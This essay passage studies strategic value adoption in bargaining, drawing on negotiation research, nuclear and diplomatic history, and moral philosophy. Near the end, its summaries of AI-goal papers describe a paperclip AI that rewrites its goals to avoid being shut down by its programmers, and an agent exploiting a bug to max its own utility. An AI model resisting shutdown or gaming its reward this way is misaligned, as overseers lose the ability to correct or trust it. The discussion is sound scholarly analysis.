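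Some studies come closer to Ada's situation by changing or measuring what negotiators want. Hossiep, Harnack and Bürkner (2020), in *Goal Setting in Distributive and Integrative Negotiations*, pooled experiments on targets and found that people with more difficult goals got more for themselves, whether or not both sides could gain by trading concessions across issues. Because negotiators try to reach their targets, this is better evidence about raised aspirations than studies of tough talk. But a person can miss a target and still be glad of the deal, whereas Ada has a strict minimum.

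Vaccaro and Curhan cite research by Barry and Friedman in which agreeable people did worse when bargaining over a single price, but not when there were several issues to trade. Ambitious offers likewise have a smaller effect in complicated negotiations. Both findings suggest that hard bargaining would gain Ada less in a broad settlement than in a dispute about land alone. However, neither involved a person who refused to trade one of the issues at all.

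*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes simulated freight carriers bargaining with a broker. The hardline carrier was supposed to open near the top of its price range, concede very little in the early rounds and leave in round eight if there was no deal. Some carriers were simple programs that followed these rules exactly, and others were language models playing the same part. Across the hardline persona and a similar one that relied on an extreme opening, the language models agreed 63 percent of the time and the programs 4.4 percent. The broker also got better prices from the language models. Since language models told to hold firm often give in, persona experiments may overstate how many deals a truly immovable party would reach.

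In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026), disagreeable agents running on GPT-4o revised their opening offer in 90 percent of negotiations but accepted a deal in only 1 percent. The researchers compared them with agents ordered never to accept a deal. Both groups reached almost no deals, but they bargained differently. When the model was Claude, disagreeable agents revised their offers in 36 percent of negotiations, while those ordered to refuse never did. Ada belongs in neither group, because she would gladly accept 80 parcels. Vaccaro and Curhan caution that the warmth or dominance an AI agent displays may not reflect a stable disposition like a human negotiator's.

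Hard bargaining could work better in an AI-run settlement than in the experiments. Offended people walk away from deals that would benefit them, as some participants who faced stubborn robots did, and this limits what a hardliner can win. An AI that computed a settlement from people's values would not take offence on Ben's behalf, though it might count his resentment as one more preference.

Of the 374 results that Petrowsky and colleagues collected, 357 came from one-time encounters. This is usually a weakness of the research, but it is closer to an advantage for studying value bargaining, because a final settlement might happen only once, with no later round in which Ben could refuse to deal with Ada. Other people might still avoid her during the years before the settlement.

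The low stakes are a more serious problem. All but eight of the 374 results came from imagined scenarios, laboratories or classrooms, where participants lose little if they fail to agree. Most of the negotiations were about money, and a buyer who overpays for a sugar bowl hasn't compromised their values. Experiments on sacred values, which people refuse to trade for money, are closer to Ada's case than any of these tasks.

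## Uncompromising leaders and movements in politics and diplomacy

Unlike most bargaining experiments, international politics has sincere hardliners, and a failed negotiation can end in war. But there is no control group, so it is hard to tell whether a leader or movement gained from an uncompromising reputation or from other advantages they had.

### The madman theory

In a 1959 lecture, Daniel Ellsberg, an American nuclear strategist, considered a blackmailer who threatens a war that would ruin both sides. Nobody would believe this threat from a sensible person, so the blackmailer does better by being "convincingly mad". *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus, 2019) explains that Ellsberg described two ways to do this. The blackmailer might seem unpredictable, so that the victim thinks anything has at least a 1 percent chance of happening. Or the blackmailer might be consistent and rational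 but have unusual values, such as not minding the costs of war or caring about nothing short of total victory. Ada's belief that 60 parcels are worthless is a mild case of unusual values.

Even a small chance of war is enough to give one side leverage if the war would be bad enough, and Yudkowsky's hostile minority got its leverage in the same way.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, made a similar argument, which Richard Nixon called the "madman theory." Nixon told his aide H. R. Haldeman that he wanted the North Vietnamese to think he was obsessed with communism and might do anything to end the war. In 1969 he raised the alert level of some nuclear forces, hoping to frighten the Soviet Union into pressing North Vietnam to negotiate, but the war continued. Seitz and Talmadge (2025), in *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work*, report that Moscow noticed the alert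 but couldn't tell what it meant, and may have connected it with the Soviet border conflict with China.

Ellsberg later wrote that he had never thought the strategy advisable for an American leader. He told McManus that he had intended it as a warning about how adversaries might behave.

### Extreme about one issue or about everything

A threat works only if the other side believes that giving in will keep it safe. Schelling pointed out that "One more step and I shoot" deters nobody who expects to be shot anyway. McManus uses this point to explain why some kinds of apparent madness should help a leader and others should hurt. Opponents of a leader with extreme aims on one issue can concede that issue and expect the threats to stop. If the leader has extreme aims on everything, the threats are just as believable, but opponents can expect the next demand to be as bad as this one, so they may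 prefer to fight before the leader gets stronger.

Hitler's career illustrates both possibilities. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, called him "half mad" in September 1938, then met him and told the cabinet that he showed no signs of insanity. British officials believed Hitler would fight for the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. They also believed, or at least hoped, that he only wanted to unite Germans in one country, so Britain and France let him take the territory. Six months later he occupied Prague, a mostly Czech city. Britain then promised to defend Poland, and Hitler's demands on Poland led to war.

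McManus compares this case with three others. The outcomes in the last column fit her predictions reasonably well.

| Leader and dispute | How adversaries saw him | Predicted effect on his bargaining | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitler, the Sudetenland | Extreme aims on one issue | Helpful | Britain and France gave in |
| Khrushchev, Berlin | Rational until someone provoked him | Potentially helpful | The United States stayed in West Berlin |
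| Saddam Hussein, against George W. Bush | Extreme aims on everything | Harmful | The United States overthrew him |
| Muammar al-Qaddafi, against Reagan | Liable to lash out at any time | Harmful | The United States bombed Libya |

McManus presents her four cases only as evidence that the theory is plausible. They can't establish a pattern, especially since she chose them knowing how each had ended. She also notes that other factors, such as the opponents' determination, affected the outcomes.

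Her argument depends on disputes arising one after another. In a footnote she considers a single grand bargain over every issue in the world, but sets it aside as probably less realistic. Value bargaining run by an AI would be such a bargain. If the AI also enforced the result permanently, giving in to someone with extreme aims on every issue would not invite further demands, so the main penalty for limitless ambition would disappear.

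### What happens to leaders with a reputation for madness

McManus (2020), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, tested the theory statistically. She measured each leader's reputation by how often news reports described them as mad, then compared how leaders fared in military disputes. Her corrected results cover 62,384 observations, each covering a pair of countries in one year, and 759 disputes in which one country threatened or used force against another.

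Other countries were several times as likely to start a dispute with a leader who had a strong reputation for madness as with one who had none, the opposite of what we would expect if madness deterred attackers. Even a slight reputation raised the risk by roughly half. These increases are large, but disputes were rare, with an average risk of only about 0.7 percent a year.

A strong reputation for madness also seems to have hurt leaders who started disputes. By a rough conversion of McManus's estimates, their targets fought back nearly 60 percent of the time, compared with about 40 percent for targets of other leaders. When somebody else started the dispute, leaders with strong reputations fought back only about half as often as others did, though one might expect the opposite of madmen.

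Leaders with a slight reputation for madness did meet less resistance if their country had under about 40 percent of the two sides' combined military strength. This fits McManus's explanation, because conceding to a weak country is safer than conceding to a strong one that might come back for more. Her later research found that a reputation for madness makes threats more credible and promises of peace less so, according to *Crazy Like a Fox?*, a notice of her talk from the business school CEIBS.

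The results about who fights back are fragile. Leaders with strong reputations started only about 15 of the 759 disputes, and the extra resistance they met disappears if McManus averages their reputations over five or ten years. The result about deterrence still holds after that change, but it depends heavily on a few people. Saddam Hussein appears in 12 of the 20 observations that influence it most.

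Campbell-Seremetis (2020) criticizes the measure itself in the doctoral dissertation *Fanatics, Fools, and Madmen*, arguing that press descriptions don't show what decision makers actually believed. The dissertation relies instead on survey experiments and a history of American diplomacy in the Korean War, but reaches a similar conclusion, that leaders whom others consider irrational face more threats and force and get worse outcomes.

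Survey experiments avoid one problem with historical data because the researcher randomly assigns who reads about a leader who seems mad. *Madman or Mad Genius?* (Schwartz 2023) reports five such experiments and finds more support for the madman theory than most earlier research did. Apparent madness gave a leader a limited advantage over foreign adversaries but significantly hurt the leader's standing with their own public. Survey respondents aren't heads of government, and they only imagined the crisis. Still, Schwartz and McManus agree that any gains are small or depend on special conditions.

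### Constraints at home

A negotiator who answers to uncompromising people can refuse to compromise without seeming mad. In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a "two-level game", in which leaders bargain with each other and then have to get the agreement accepted at home. He called the set of agreements that would pass at home a "win-set". A negotiator with a small win-set can truthfully tell the other side that a less generous deal would fail.

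Suppose Ada and Ben each represent a movement that must approve the division of the land. Each movement will accept 30 parcels or more, so any deal that gives Ada between 30 and 70 will pass. If Ada's members come to insist on at least 60, only deals that give her between 60 and 70 will pass, and the most Ben can get falls from 70 parcels to 40. But if Ben's members then insist on at least 50, no deal will pass.

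Leaders can also constrain themselves. In 1994 James Fearon argued that a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down suffers politically at home, a penalty called an audience cost. Foreign governments know this, so they find the threat more believable.

The evidence for deliberate use of either tactic is weak. A 1993 collection of case studies that Putnam edited with Peter Evans and Harold Jacobson found that leaders seldom tried to tie their own hands and that it seldom worked when they did. Most preferred to keep their options open. Michael Tomz showed in survey experiments in 2007 that Americans disapprove more of a president who makes a threat and backs down than of one who stays out altogether. But the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises and found little sign that audience costs, the domestic penalty for backing down, had decided any of them.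 So the penalty seems to be real, but foreign governments seem to give it little weight.

Hostile talk can also make it harder for the other side's leader to compromise. Gottfried and Trager, in *A Preference for War*, surveyed people on how they would judge a president's handling of a dispute. In some conflicts, respondents favored leaders who got an equal division, which gave a leader seeking approval reason to take risks rather than settle for less. When the foreign leader spoke aggressively, respondents gave their own leader more credit for going to war and less for compromising. If Ada's movement denounces Ben, his members may start demanding 50 parcels just because of the denunciation.

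### Tariffs and unpredictability since 2025

Donald Trump has used the madman theory more openly than any other recent leader. During trade talks with South Korea in 2017, he reportedly told his negotiator to warn the Koreans that "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute". In April 2025 he announced steep tariffs on imports from most of the world, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the approach "strategic uncertainty".

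*The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs*, an article in the foreign-policy magazine Responsible Statecraft, applies Schwartz's findings to this episode. The tariffs brought some concessions, including offers from the European Union, Vietnam and Israel to lower trade barriers, and a deal with Britain that contained limited concessions. But the tariffs were unpopular with American voters and businesses, and Trump paused many of them for 90 days before any country had signed a deal. He later cut the tariff on Chinese goods from 145 to 30 percent without any specific, substantive concession in return. Foreign governments learned that he would retreat if the tariffs did enough damage at home.

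Seitz and Talmadge see three problems with how Trump used tariffs. First, he reacted to market losses, so foreign governments doubted that he was indifferent to costs. Second, his demands were unclear, since he justified the tariffs on Canada at different times by citing defense spending, fentanyl smuggling and unfair trade. Third, Canada had little reason to believe that conceding would help, because Trump had reopened a trade agreement he had negotiated himself. Seitz and Talmadge attribute the British concessions to American economic strength and expect the tactic to fail against China or the European Union.

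That explanation is plausible but hard to prove. A country with a large economy will win some concessions by threatening tariffs no matter how its president behaves, and nobody can observe how much a calmer president would have won with the same threat. Claims that Trump's unpredictability kept Russia from invading Ukraine during his first term are hard to prove for the same reason.

In August 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* applied the theory to Trump's dealings with Iran, in which he had repeatedly announced that peace was near and then resumed military action. The article suggests that this may be deliberate, and contrasts it with Nixon's strategy, which was selective and secret. Being open about the strategy probably makes it less effective, because a government that knows about the act has less reason to believe it.

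### Militant groups and limitless aims

Many militant groups really are uncompromising, and some researchers thought this worked for them. Robert Pape studied suicide bombing campaigns from 1980 to 2003 and found that six of eleven led the government under attack to make significant policy changes.

In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, Abrahms (2006) examined a much larger sample, all 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organizations since 2001. He rated the outcomes of the 42 policy objectives that the groups had announced. By his count, they achieved three, or 7 percent. Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shiite group, achieved two of these by driving foreign troops out of southern Lebanon in 1984 and again in 2000. The third was the Tamil Tigers' seizure of territory in Sri Lanka, which he rated a partial success because they never won the independent state they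 wanted.

Groups did better when they wanted territory than when they wanted to change a country's ideology, but their choice of targets mattered more. Groups that attacked civilians more often than soldiers failed to achieve their objectives, even when those objectives were limited. Abrahms draws on social psychology to explain this. People tend to infer what someone wants from the effects of their actions, so citizens who see bombs destroy apartment blocks conclude that the bombers want to destroy their society. The group's stated demands then make little difference, because nobody expects a concession to satisfy it. Abrahms tests this explanation on the Russian apartment bombings of 1999, the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the first Palestinian uprising.

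Leaders with extreme aims on everything face the same problem, but some of these groups brought it on themselves even though their aims were limited. An AI that read people's values directly would see that a violent group wanted only a strip of land, and could offer it that land.

Abrahms and his opponents partly disagree about what counts as a success. In *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), Kydd and Walter cite the American withdrawals from Beirut and Saudi Arabia and the Philippine withdrawal from Iraq after a hostage-taking. Abrahms rated al-Qaida's aim of expelling the United States from the Persian Gulf as only a "limited success". He also argued that Pape had counted minor gains as victories. For instance, Pape credited Palestinian groups with Israel's partial withdrawals from Gaza and the West Bank in 1994, although the number of Israeli settlers rose by 167 percent in that period.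 Ten of Pape's eleven campaigns also targeted the same three countries. William Rose and Rysia Murphy replied to Abrahms in 2007 by citing the 2004 Madrid train bombings, after which Spain elected a new government and withdrew its troops from Iraq.

Abrahms's strict standard for success can understate a group's leverage. If a group demands a whole country and gets only limited concessions, he doesn't count that as a success, although the group may have won more than a moderate movement would have. He defends judging militants by their stated goals by arguing that those goals are usually no more extreme than those of their communities. That would be true of separatists with broad support, but less true of groups like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway.

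The sample is also biased because it includes only groups still active after 2001, which leaves out any that won earlier and stopped, such as the Algerian nationalists who drove out France in 1962. Abrahms presents the groups' long survival as a strength, because they had been active since 1978 on average and so had plenty of time to succeed. Because those earlier successes are missing, the true success rate for militant groups is probably higher than 7 percent, though it could still be low.

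### Values people won't sell

*Sacred bounds on the rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) examines how Israelis and Palestinians who held sacred values responded to peace deals.

Each deal required the participants' own side to give up something they considered sacred. Some deals added a material benefit, such as foreign aid, which increased violent opposition to the deal. In others, the adversary also made a symbolic compromise over one of its own sacred values, which reduced violent opposition.

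This contradicts the assumption in most bargaining theory that adding something valuable to a deal never makes it worse. If Ada regarded a forest as sacred, she would refuse Ben's offer to buy it, and the offer would make her angrier. An AI that put a price on every value could propose deals that make people less willing to compromise. It could avoid this by treating payment as part of the outcome, so that a deal with money would score lower for Ada than the same deal without it.

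The study also suggests that someone who holds a sacred value can't be bought off, but may settle for a gesture in which the adversary gives up no money or land but does concede something sacred of its own. Ada would therefore have more to gain from treating the forest as sacred if Ben also held something sacred that he could concede.

*Reframing Sacred Values* uses random samples from three publics involved in the conflict, which are better evidence than the self-selected American students common in this kind of research. But the participants judged imaginary deals, and people who say they would support violence over a hypothetical treaty might behave differently if offered a real one.

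*Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* is more optimistic. It asked representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians to evaluate the elements of 256 possible peace deals, and found 55 that both groups preferred to the status quo. The most popular deals included practical changes such as freedom of movement, prisoner releases and unrestricted access to holy sites, and generally did better than deals built around an independent Palestinian state with territorial gains. So even in a conflict known for sacred claims, both publics would accept compromise on some issues. Exposure to violence made agreement less likely.

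Sacred values can be recent or secular. The Dish's blog post *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes the anthropologist Scott Atran on experiments in which material offers also backfired over Iran's right to nuclear capability, which initially had no religious meaning. A political movement can apparently turn an ordinary demand into one that its members refuse to trade for material benefits.

### Who gets called mad

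Historical evidence may understate how often a fearsome reputation works. McManus counts military disputes, so she misses cases where a government quietly gives a feared leader what he wants. Her data on resistance start only after someone has threatened or used force, so they may mostly contain cases where intimidation had already failed.

Whether a leader is called mad can also depend on how his conflicts turn out. The political scientist Brian Rathbun argues that Winston Churchill and Ronald Reagan, both famous for their foreign-policy successes, were not rational thinkers in the usual sense, but he calls them "romantics". If observers tend to call stubborn leaders resolute when they win and crazy when they lose, a study of apparent madmen will include many who failed. Journalists may also call a leader mad because he keeps getting into conflicts. McManus tries to limit this problem by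 using each leader's reputation from the previous year and controlling for how many disputes the leader had recently started. Her deterrence result also holds when she uses only sources from outside the United States.

Even with these biases, the cases show that hardliners tended to win when their opponents believed their threats and thought their demands were limited. Hezbollah wanted foreign troops to leave Lebanon, and the governments that had sent them could withdraw them without fearing for their own countries. Hitler got the Sudetenland while others thought he would stop there. Opponents often saw no limit to the demands of hardliners who brought war on themselves, such as Saddam Hussein. Nixon and Khrushchev failed because their opponents misunderstood the threat or thought they were bluffing.

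An AI that could read everyone's values and enforce the settlement would remove most of these obstacles, so sincere extremists could probably win more than they have historically.

This history is a better guide to the years before the settlement, when people would still have to deal with each other directly. Britain and the United States fought some leaders because they expected worse from them later. If Ben could see Ada's movement becoming more extreme and knew the AI would reward that, he would have the same reason to act against her before the bargaining began.

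## Whether people can adopt values for advantage, and whether it pays them

Most of the leaders and movements in these disputes already held extreme values or pretended to. Ada would have to choose to acquire hers while she still held her old ones. She may not be able to change her values this way, and if she can, her old self may gain little from it.

### Gaining by giving up a choice

Schelling's work on commitment explains why she might want to try. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he writes that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. In bargaining, "weakness is often strength", and freedom may only be the freedom to give in. For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so an enemy who sees the fire has to plan for a fight to the end.

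In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a man who resists a threat by altering his own mind, rather than by limiting his options as he would by burning a bridge. A robber threatens to shoot the man's children one by one unless he opens his safe within five minutes, and the police are fifteen minutes away. If the man hands over his gold, the robber will probably kill the whole family to avoid being identified. If he refuses, the robber will probably kill a child to show that he means it. So the man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane. He tells the robber that he loves his children and therefore wants them killed, and when the robber tortures him, he asks for more. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee.

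Parfit calls this case "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery" and describes it as rational irrationality. It is rational for the man to take the drug, but what he does under its influence is still irrational.

Another of Parfit's examples is closer to Ada's situation. He supposes that nobody can deceive anyone, perhaps because lie detectors are cheap and accurate, and that everyone always does what is best for themselves. One person then becomes a "threat-fulfiller", who carries out threats even when this leaves them worse off. If others need the threat-fulfiller's help with a project, the threat-fulfiller can demand the largest share, and the others will agree because the alternative is no project. Parfit remarks that such a person should welcome infallible lie detectors.

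The defense is to become a "threat-ignorer", who never gives in to threats. Nobody who fulfills threats would threaten a known threat-ignorer, because the threat would fail and carrying it out would hurt both sides. But this defense wouldn't help Ben against Ada. Parfit counts a statement as a threat only if carrying it out would be worse for both people. If it would be worse only for the listener, he calls it a warning. If Ada had said before her conversion that she would refuse 60 parcels, she would have been making a threat. After her conversion, the same statement is a warning, because she now thinks 60 parcels are worth nothing.

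The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions work as commitments of this kind. People who get angry when someone cheats them may take revenge even when it harms them more than the cheating did, and others who expect this are less likely to cheat them. The anger helps only if others can recognize it, so Frank emphasized signs that are hard to fake, such as blushing. On his account, people get this advantage from their temperament without choosing it, whereas Ada would have to produce it on purpose.

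### Corrupting oneself on purpose

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Kavka asks what a good person would have to do to acquire such a disposition. He imagines a country that can reliably protect itself from nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate, and whose rival would probably learn of a bluff through leaks or spies. Retaliating would be wrong, because it would kill millions of innocent people and might end the human race. Kavka argues that the country should still form the intention to retaliate, because the intention will very likely prevent the attack.

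However, a rational and moral person can't simply form the intention to retaliate, even by making a solemn pledge, if they know they would have conclusive reasons not to carry it out. To form it, they would have to become a worse person, for example one who cares more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka concludes that a good person should sometimes try to corrupt themselves.

One objection is that bluffing would be easier than adopting the values. Kavka replies that people can bluff while they try to make the bluff true. But Ada couldn't bluff an AI that read her values.

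He also argues that someone who already intends to retaliate could do wrong by reforming. Someone who had harsh values before value bargaining began would have a similar, though selfish, reason not to become gentler. This temptation may be more common than the temptation to adopt harsh values, because giving in to it takes no effort.

Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to act on a disposition that was rational to acquire. David Gauthier argued that it is, as long as having the disposition is good for you. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replies with a story about two people on a desert island. One tries to enslave the other by threatening to blow them both up. The other becomes a threat-ignorer to stay free. Then, in a careless moment, the bomber demands a coconut, the threat-ignorer refuses, and both die. Parfit thinks becoming a threat-ignorer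 was rational but refusing the coconut was not. MacIntosh (2013) argues that a person who would benefit from having an intention should first revise their aims, so that carrying out the intention serves the new ones.

MacIntosh's proposal closely matches strategic adoption. When the converted Ada turns down 55 parcels, the refusal is no mistake by her new aims, though by her old ones it is as pointless as dying for a coconut. All of these philosophers accept that it can be rational to become such a person, so the question for Ada is whether converting would serve her old aims.

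### The test by the old values

In Kavka's example, the intention has its good effect without anyone acting on it, and in Parfit's robbery the drug soon wears off. Ada's new values, however, would last and determine how she used whatever she won, which is the main obstacle to adopting values strategically.

Suppose a change in values would raise Ada's share of a resource from 1/3 to 1/2. By her old values, the change is worthwhile only if the new Ada's use of each unit is worth more than 2/3 as much as the old Ada's use would have been. If it is worth only 60 percent as much, the larger share is worth 0.30 by her old values, less than the 0.33 she could have had. In general, if her share rises from s to s′, the new use of each unit must be worth more than s/s′ as much as the old use.

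The table applies this test to changes that gained Ada land under the Nash solution with certain outcomes. The last two rows assume that if the talks fail, each side gets half the land and may poison the other's river.

| Change in Ada | Parcels before | Parcels after | Worth of each new parcel by her old values | New share by her old values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regards 60 parcels or fewer as worthless | 50 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
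| Loses her caution but keeps her share safe | 33 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Loses her caution and bets her share on a coin toss | 33 | 50 | 0.5 | 25 |
| Acquires a grudge against Ben's townspeople | 50 | 85 | 1 | 85 |
| Joins a creed that hates them and fills half its land with fortresses | 50 | 85 | 0.5 | 42.5 |

Ada's share rises from a third to a half because she loses her caution. She still loves wilderness, but she would now accept an even bet that either doubled her half of the land or lost all of it. The old Ada valued a coin toss for all the land no more than a guaranteed quarter, which is less than the third she would have had without converting. So if the new Ada makes the bet, converting has made things worse by her old standards.

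A high minimum passes the test easily when a deal is certain, but it also makes a deal less likely. Suppose Ada doesn't know how much land there will be to divide, and every amount up to 100 parcels is equally likely. If she regards m parcels or fewer as worthless, she gets nothing when there are fewer than m, and half the total plus half of m when there are more. On average she gets 25 + 0.5m − 0.0075m² parcels.

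| Ada's minimum | Chance of no deal | Parcels she can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 20 | 20% | 32 |
| 33 | 33% | 33 |
| 50 | 50% | 31 |
| 60 | 60% | 28 |
| 80 | 80% | 17 |

The best minimum for her to adopt is 33 parcels. With a minimum above 67, she does worse than if she had never changed. So becoming moderately more demanding can help when people are uncertain about what they will be dividing, but becoming fanatical can be a mistake even if the new self would use every parcel exactly as the old one would have.

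The narrow grudge in the table passes the test because it changes nothing else about Ada. Converting to a real hostile creed would usually also bring demands on her land, money and loyalty. To match her original 50 parcels, she would have to keep at least 59 percent of the 85 for wilderness.

Ada's old self may also care about the people she learns to hate. Suppose she doubles her share from 1 to 2 percent by coming to want a hell for the other 99 people, which her old self thought 100 times as bad as a universe of wilderness is good. If the talks fail, a random draw gives the new Ada a 1 percent chance of creating that hell. To the old Ada, that risk is as bad as losing a universe of wilderness, while converting could gain her at most 1 percent of one. A 1 percent chance that the talks fail is enough to cancel the gain. Someone who had never cared about the other 99 would still gain as long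 as that chance was below 50 percent.

### Why most agents keep their goals

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. The usual reason is that an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self still pursues it. But he allowed for some exceptions, such as an agent that adds a taste for costly revenge to its utility function and shows this to its opponents to deter attacks.

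Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop this exception in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. They identify three conditions that account for most cases in which an AI would want to change its goals: it expects the change to advance its old goals, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its goals. An agent far more powerful than everyone else would therefore have no reason to change.

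In their opening story, an AI that wants only paperclips realizes that its programmers will probably turn it off. It changes its goals to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, because it expects to make more paperclips that way than if it were turned off. Later, it adopts an extreme aversion to giving in to blackmail.

Changing its goals for advantage can thus make an agent kinder. Parfit thought that, if nobody could deceive anyone, people would benefit from becoming trustworthy, because others would then make agreements with them. An AI that enforced a settlement over human values would weaken this incentive, because it would make people keep their promises whether or not they were trustworthy. But insisting on a high minimum could still get them a larger share.

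In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out mathematically whether three kinds of agent would preserve their goals. An agent that judges each future outcome by the goals it will have at the time has an incentive to adopt goals that are trivially easy to satisfy. A chess program of this kind that finds a bug might use it to set its own utility to the maximum and stop trying to win. An agent that doesn't foresee how a modification will affect its later behavior is indifferent to modifications, so it may damage itself by accident. Only an agent that foresees the effects and judges them by its current goals reliably avoids harmful changes.

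People can make both mistakes in the faulty designs. A recruit may imagine how proud they will feel of the movement's victories, but that pride would reflect their new values rather than their current ones. They may also underestimate how much membership will change them.

The proof assumes that what the agent observes doesn't depend on how it has modified itself. Value bargaining violates this assumption, because the AI looks at Ada's values and gives her more land because of them. So the theorem doesn't show that a clear-sighted Ada would keep her old values. The rule for judging a change still applies. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), from the same line of work, quotes a version of it from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose design for a self-rewriting program can change its goals only after proving that the change is useful by its present goals.

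### How people might change themselves

People can't rewrite their goals as a program can, but they can put themselves in situations likely to change those goals. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) cites Aristotle's view that people become just by doing what is just, even if they first do it for the wrong reasons. If habit can also create less admirable values, Ada could try to acquire her minimum by speaking and voting for years as if 60 parcels were an insult.

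Joining a group is another method. Kavka mentions a lazy but ambitious student who enrolls at a good college, hoping to pick up the habits of harder-working classmates. A mild-mannered youth who joins a violent gang risks changing in the same way. Neither can control exactly what they will become. Suppose Ada joins a movement to acquire a minimum of 60 parcels, which would get her 80 parcels instead of 50. If there is more than a 37.5 percent chance that the movement will turn her into someone whose use of the land is worthless by her old values, she should expect to lose by joining.

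People can lose a new belief or value if they remember why they adopted it. Parfit imagines a dying man who pays a hypnotist to convince him that he is healthy. The hypnotist must also make him forget the payment, because he would stop believing he was healthy if he remembered it. Parfit thinks the same is true of beliefs about what is rational. Tastes are probably easier to keep, since someone who learned to like coffee to fit in can remember this and still like it. So Ada might find it easier to keep a passion for vast forests than a belief that Ben's townspeople deserve to suffer, because the passion doesn't depend on any claim being true.

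Miller and his co-authors note that if an agent can alter its utility function, others have less reason to trust its reputation. If Ada could adopt a minimum in an afternoon, Ben might expect her to drop it just as quickly. The slow methods are more convincing, but she would have to start them long before she knew how the bargaining would work.

Ada could also change other people's values. Parents have always tried to pass on their creeds, mostly out of sincere belief. If Ada raised a child to be uncompromising about wilderness, she could keep her own flexible values while her child lived with the drawbacks of inflexible ones. But the child's share would serve Ada's aims only if the child used it as she would, and children often don't do what their parents intended.

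A person could also let someone more extreme bargain for them. Kavka notes that a person whose threats aren't believable can hand control of the punishment to someone known to be eager to inflict it, or to an automatic machine. If Ada could send a zealot to negotiate for her and keep control of the land afterwards, she would still value every parcel as much as before. This would pass the test more easily than any change in Ada herself. CEV doesn't allow this, because the AI would extrapolate each person's own volition. It could still happen if governments or organizations bargained for their members and could choose their own representatives.

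### Toughness that evolves

Toughness can also spread without anyone choosing it, if tough people do better and more of the next generation resembles them. In a 2004 model, Aviad Heifetz and Ella Segev found that evolution favors moderate toughness when bargainers can recognize how tough others are. Tougher people get better terms but lose some deals that would have benefited them, much as Ada does when she doesn't know how much land there will be.

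In a 2007 model by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, people act on their preferences, but their material success determines how many descendants they have. If people can't see each other's preferences, no one will make concessions to an unusually tough person, so toughness brings no advantage. The only stable outcomes are then those in which everyone does what is materially best for them, given what others do.

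If preferences are fully visible, toughness does less well than one might expect, because only efficient outcomes can be stable. Suppose everyone insists on 60 of 100 parcels, so all deals fail. Newcomers who also insist on 60 when dealing with the existing population, but split the land evenly with each other, would do better and spread. This process takes generations, though, and bargaining over values might happen only once.

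### Eating meat in order to stop

Something like strategic adoption can arise in ordinary life when people reward each other for behaving better. Ord calls an exchange moral trade when differences in people's moral views make it possible. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares mostly about animals, and Paul eats meat and cares about global poverty. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. She used to give about $100 a year, so the deal sends several hundred dollars more to the poor, and both think it makes the world better.

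The agreement depends on what Ord calls counterfactual trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul wouldn't have given up meat anyway, and Paul has to believe that she wouldn't have donated more anyway. Contracts can't settle this, and even Paul may not know what he would have done. Ord thinks the problem is smallest in short agreements between friends or people of known character.

In *Counterfactual Trust*, the blogger jefftk (2014) points out that a thriving market in such promises would give people an incentive to behave badly. Some might eat meat only so that others would pay them to stop. He compares this to a neighbor who proposes adding a second story that would block your ocean view. If the neighbor wants the extra floor but you value the view more, paying them to drop the plan benefits you both. But you can't easily tell whether they want the floor or only the payment, and jefftk suggests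 this is why we prohibit such deals as extortion.

Taking up meat would pass the test by Paul's old values, because he doesn't think animals matter morally and the poor get several hundred dollars a year. By Victoria's values, she gets nothing from the deal if Paul wouldn't otherwise have eaten meat.

At first, Paul needs to change only his diet, and an AI that read his mind would see that he didn't care about meat. But after a few years he might come to love it, which would make his demand sincere. Ord expects habit to help Victoria too. Paying Paul to avoid meat may gradually make him more compassionate towards animals, until he no longer needs the payment. Victoria could then stop paying, because either of them can end the deal at any time. A permanent settlement would instead fix her payment based on what Paul wanted when the AI read his values, so he would benefit from learning to love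 meat before then.

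## Whether extrapolation would undo a strategically adopted value

Paul gains from learning to love meat only if the AI takes that preference as given. Under CEV, the AI would first work out what Paul would want if he knew how farm animals live, had considered the arguments about them, and understood how he came to enjoy meat so much. Under those conditions, he might no longer want meat.

Ada's minimum would go through the same process. The result depends on whether she is bluffing, has vowed to hold out for 80 parcels while still valuing every parcel equally, or has really come to find 60 parcels worthless.

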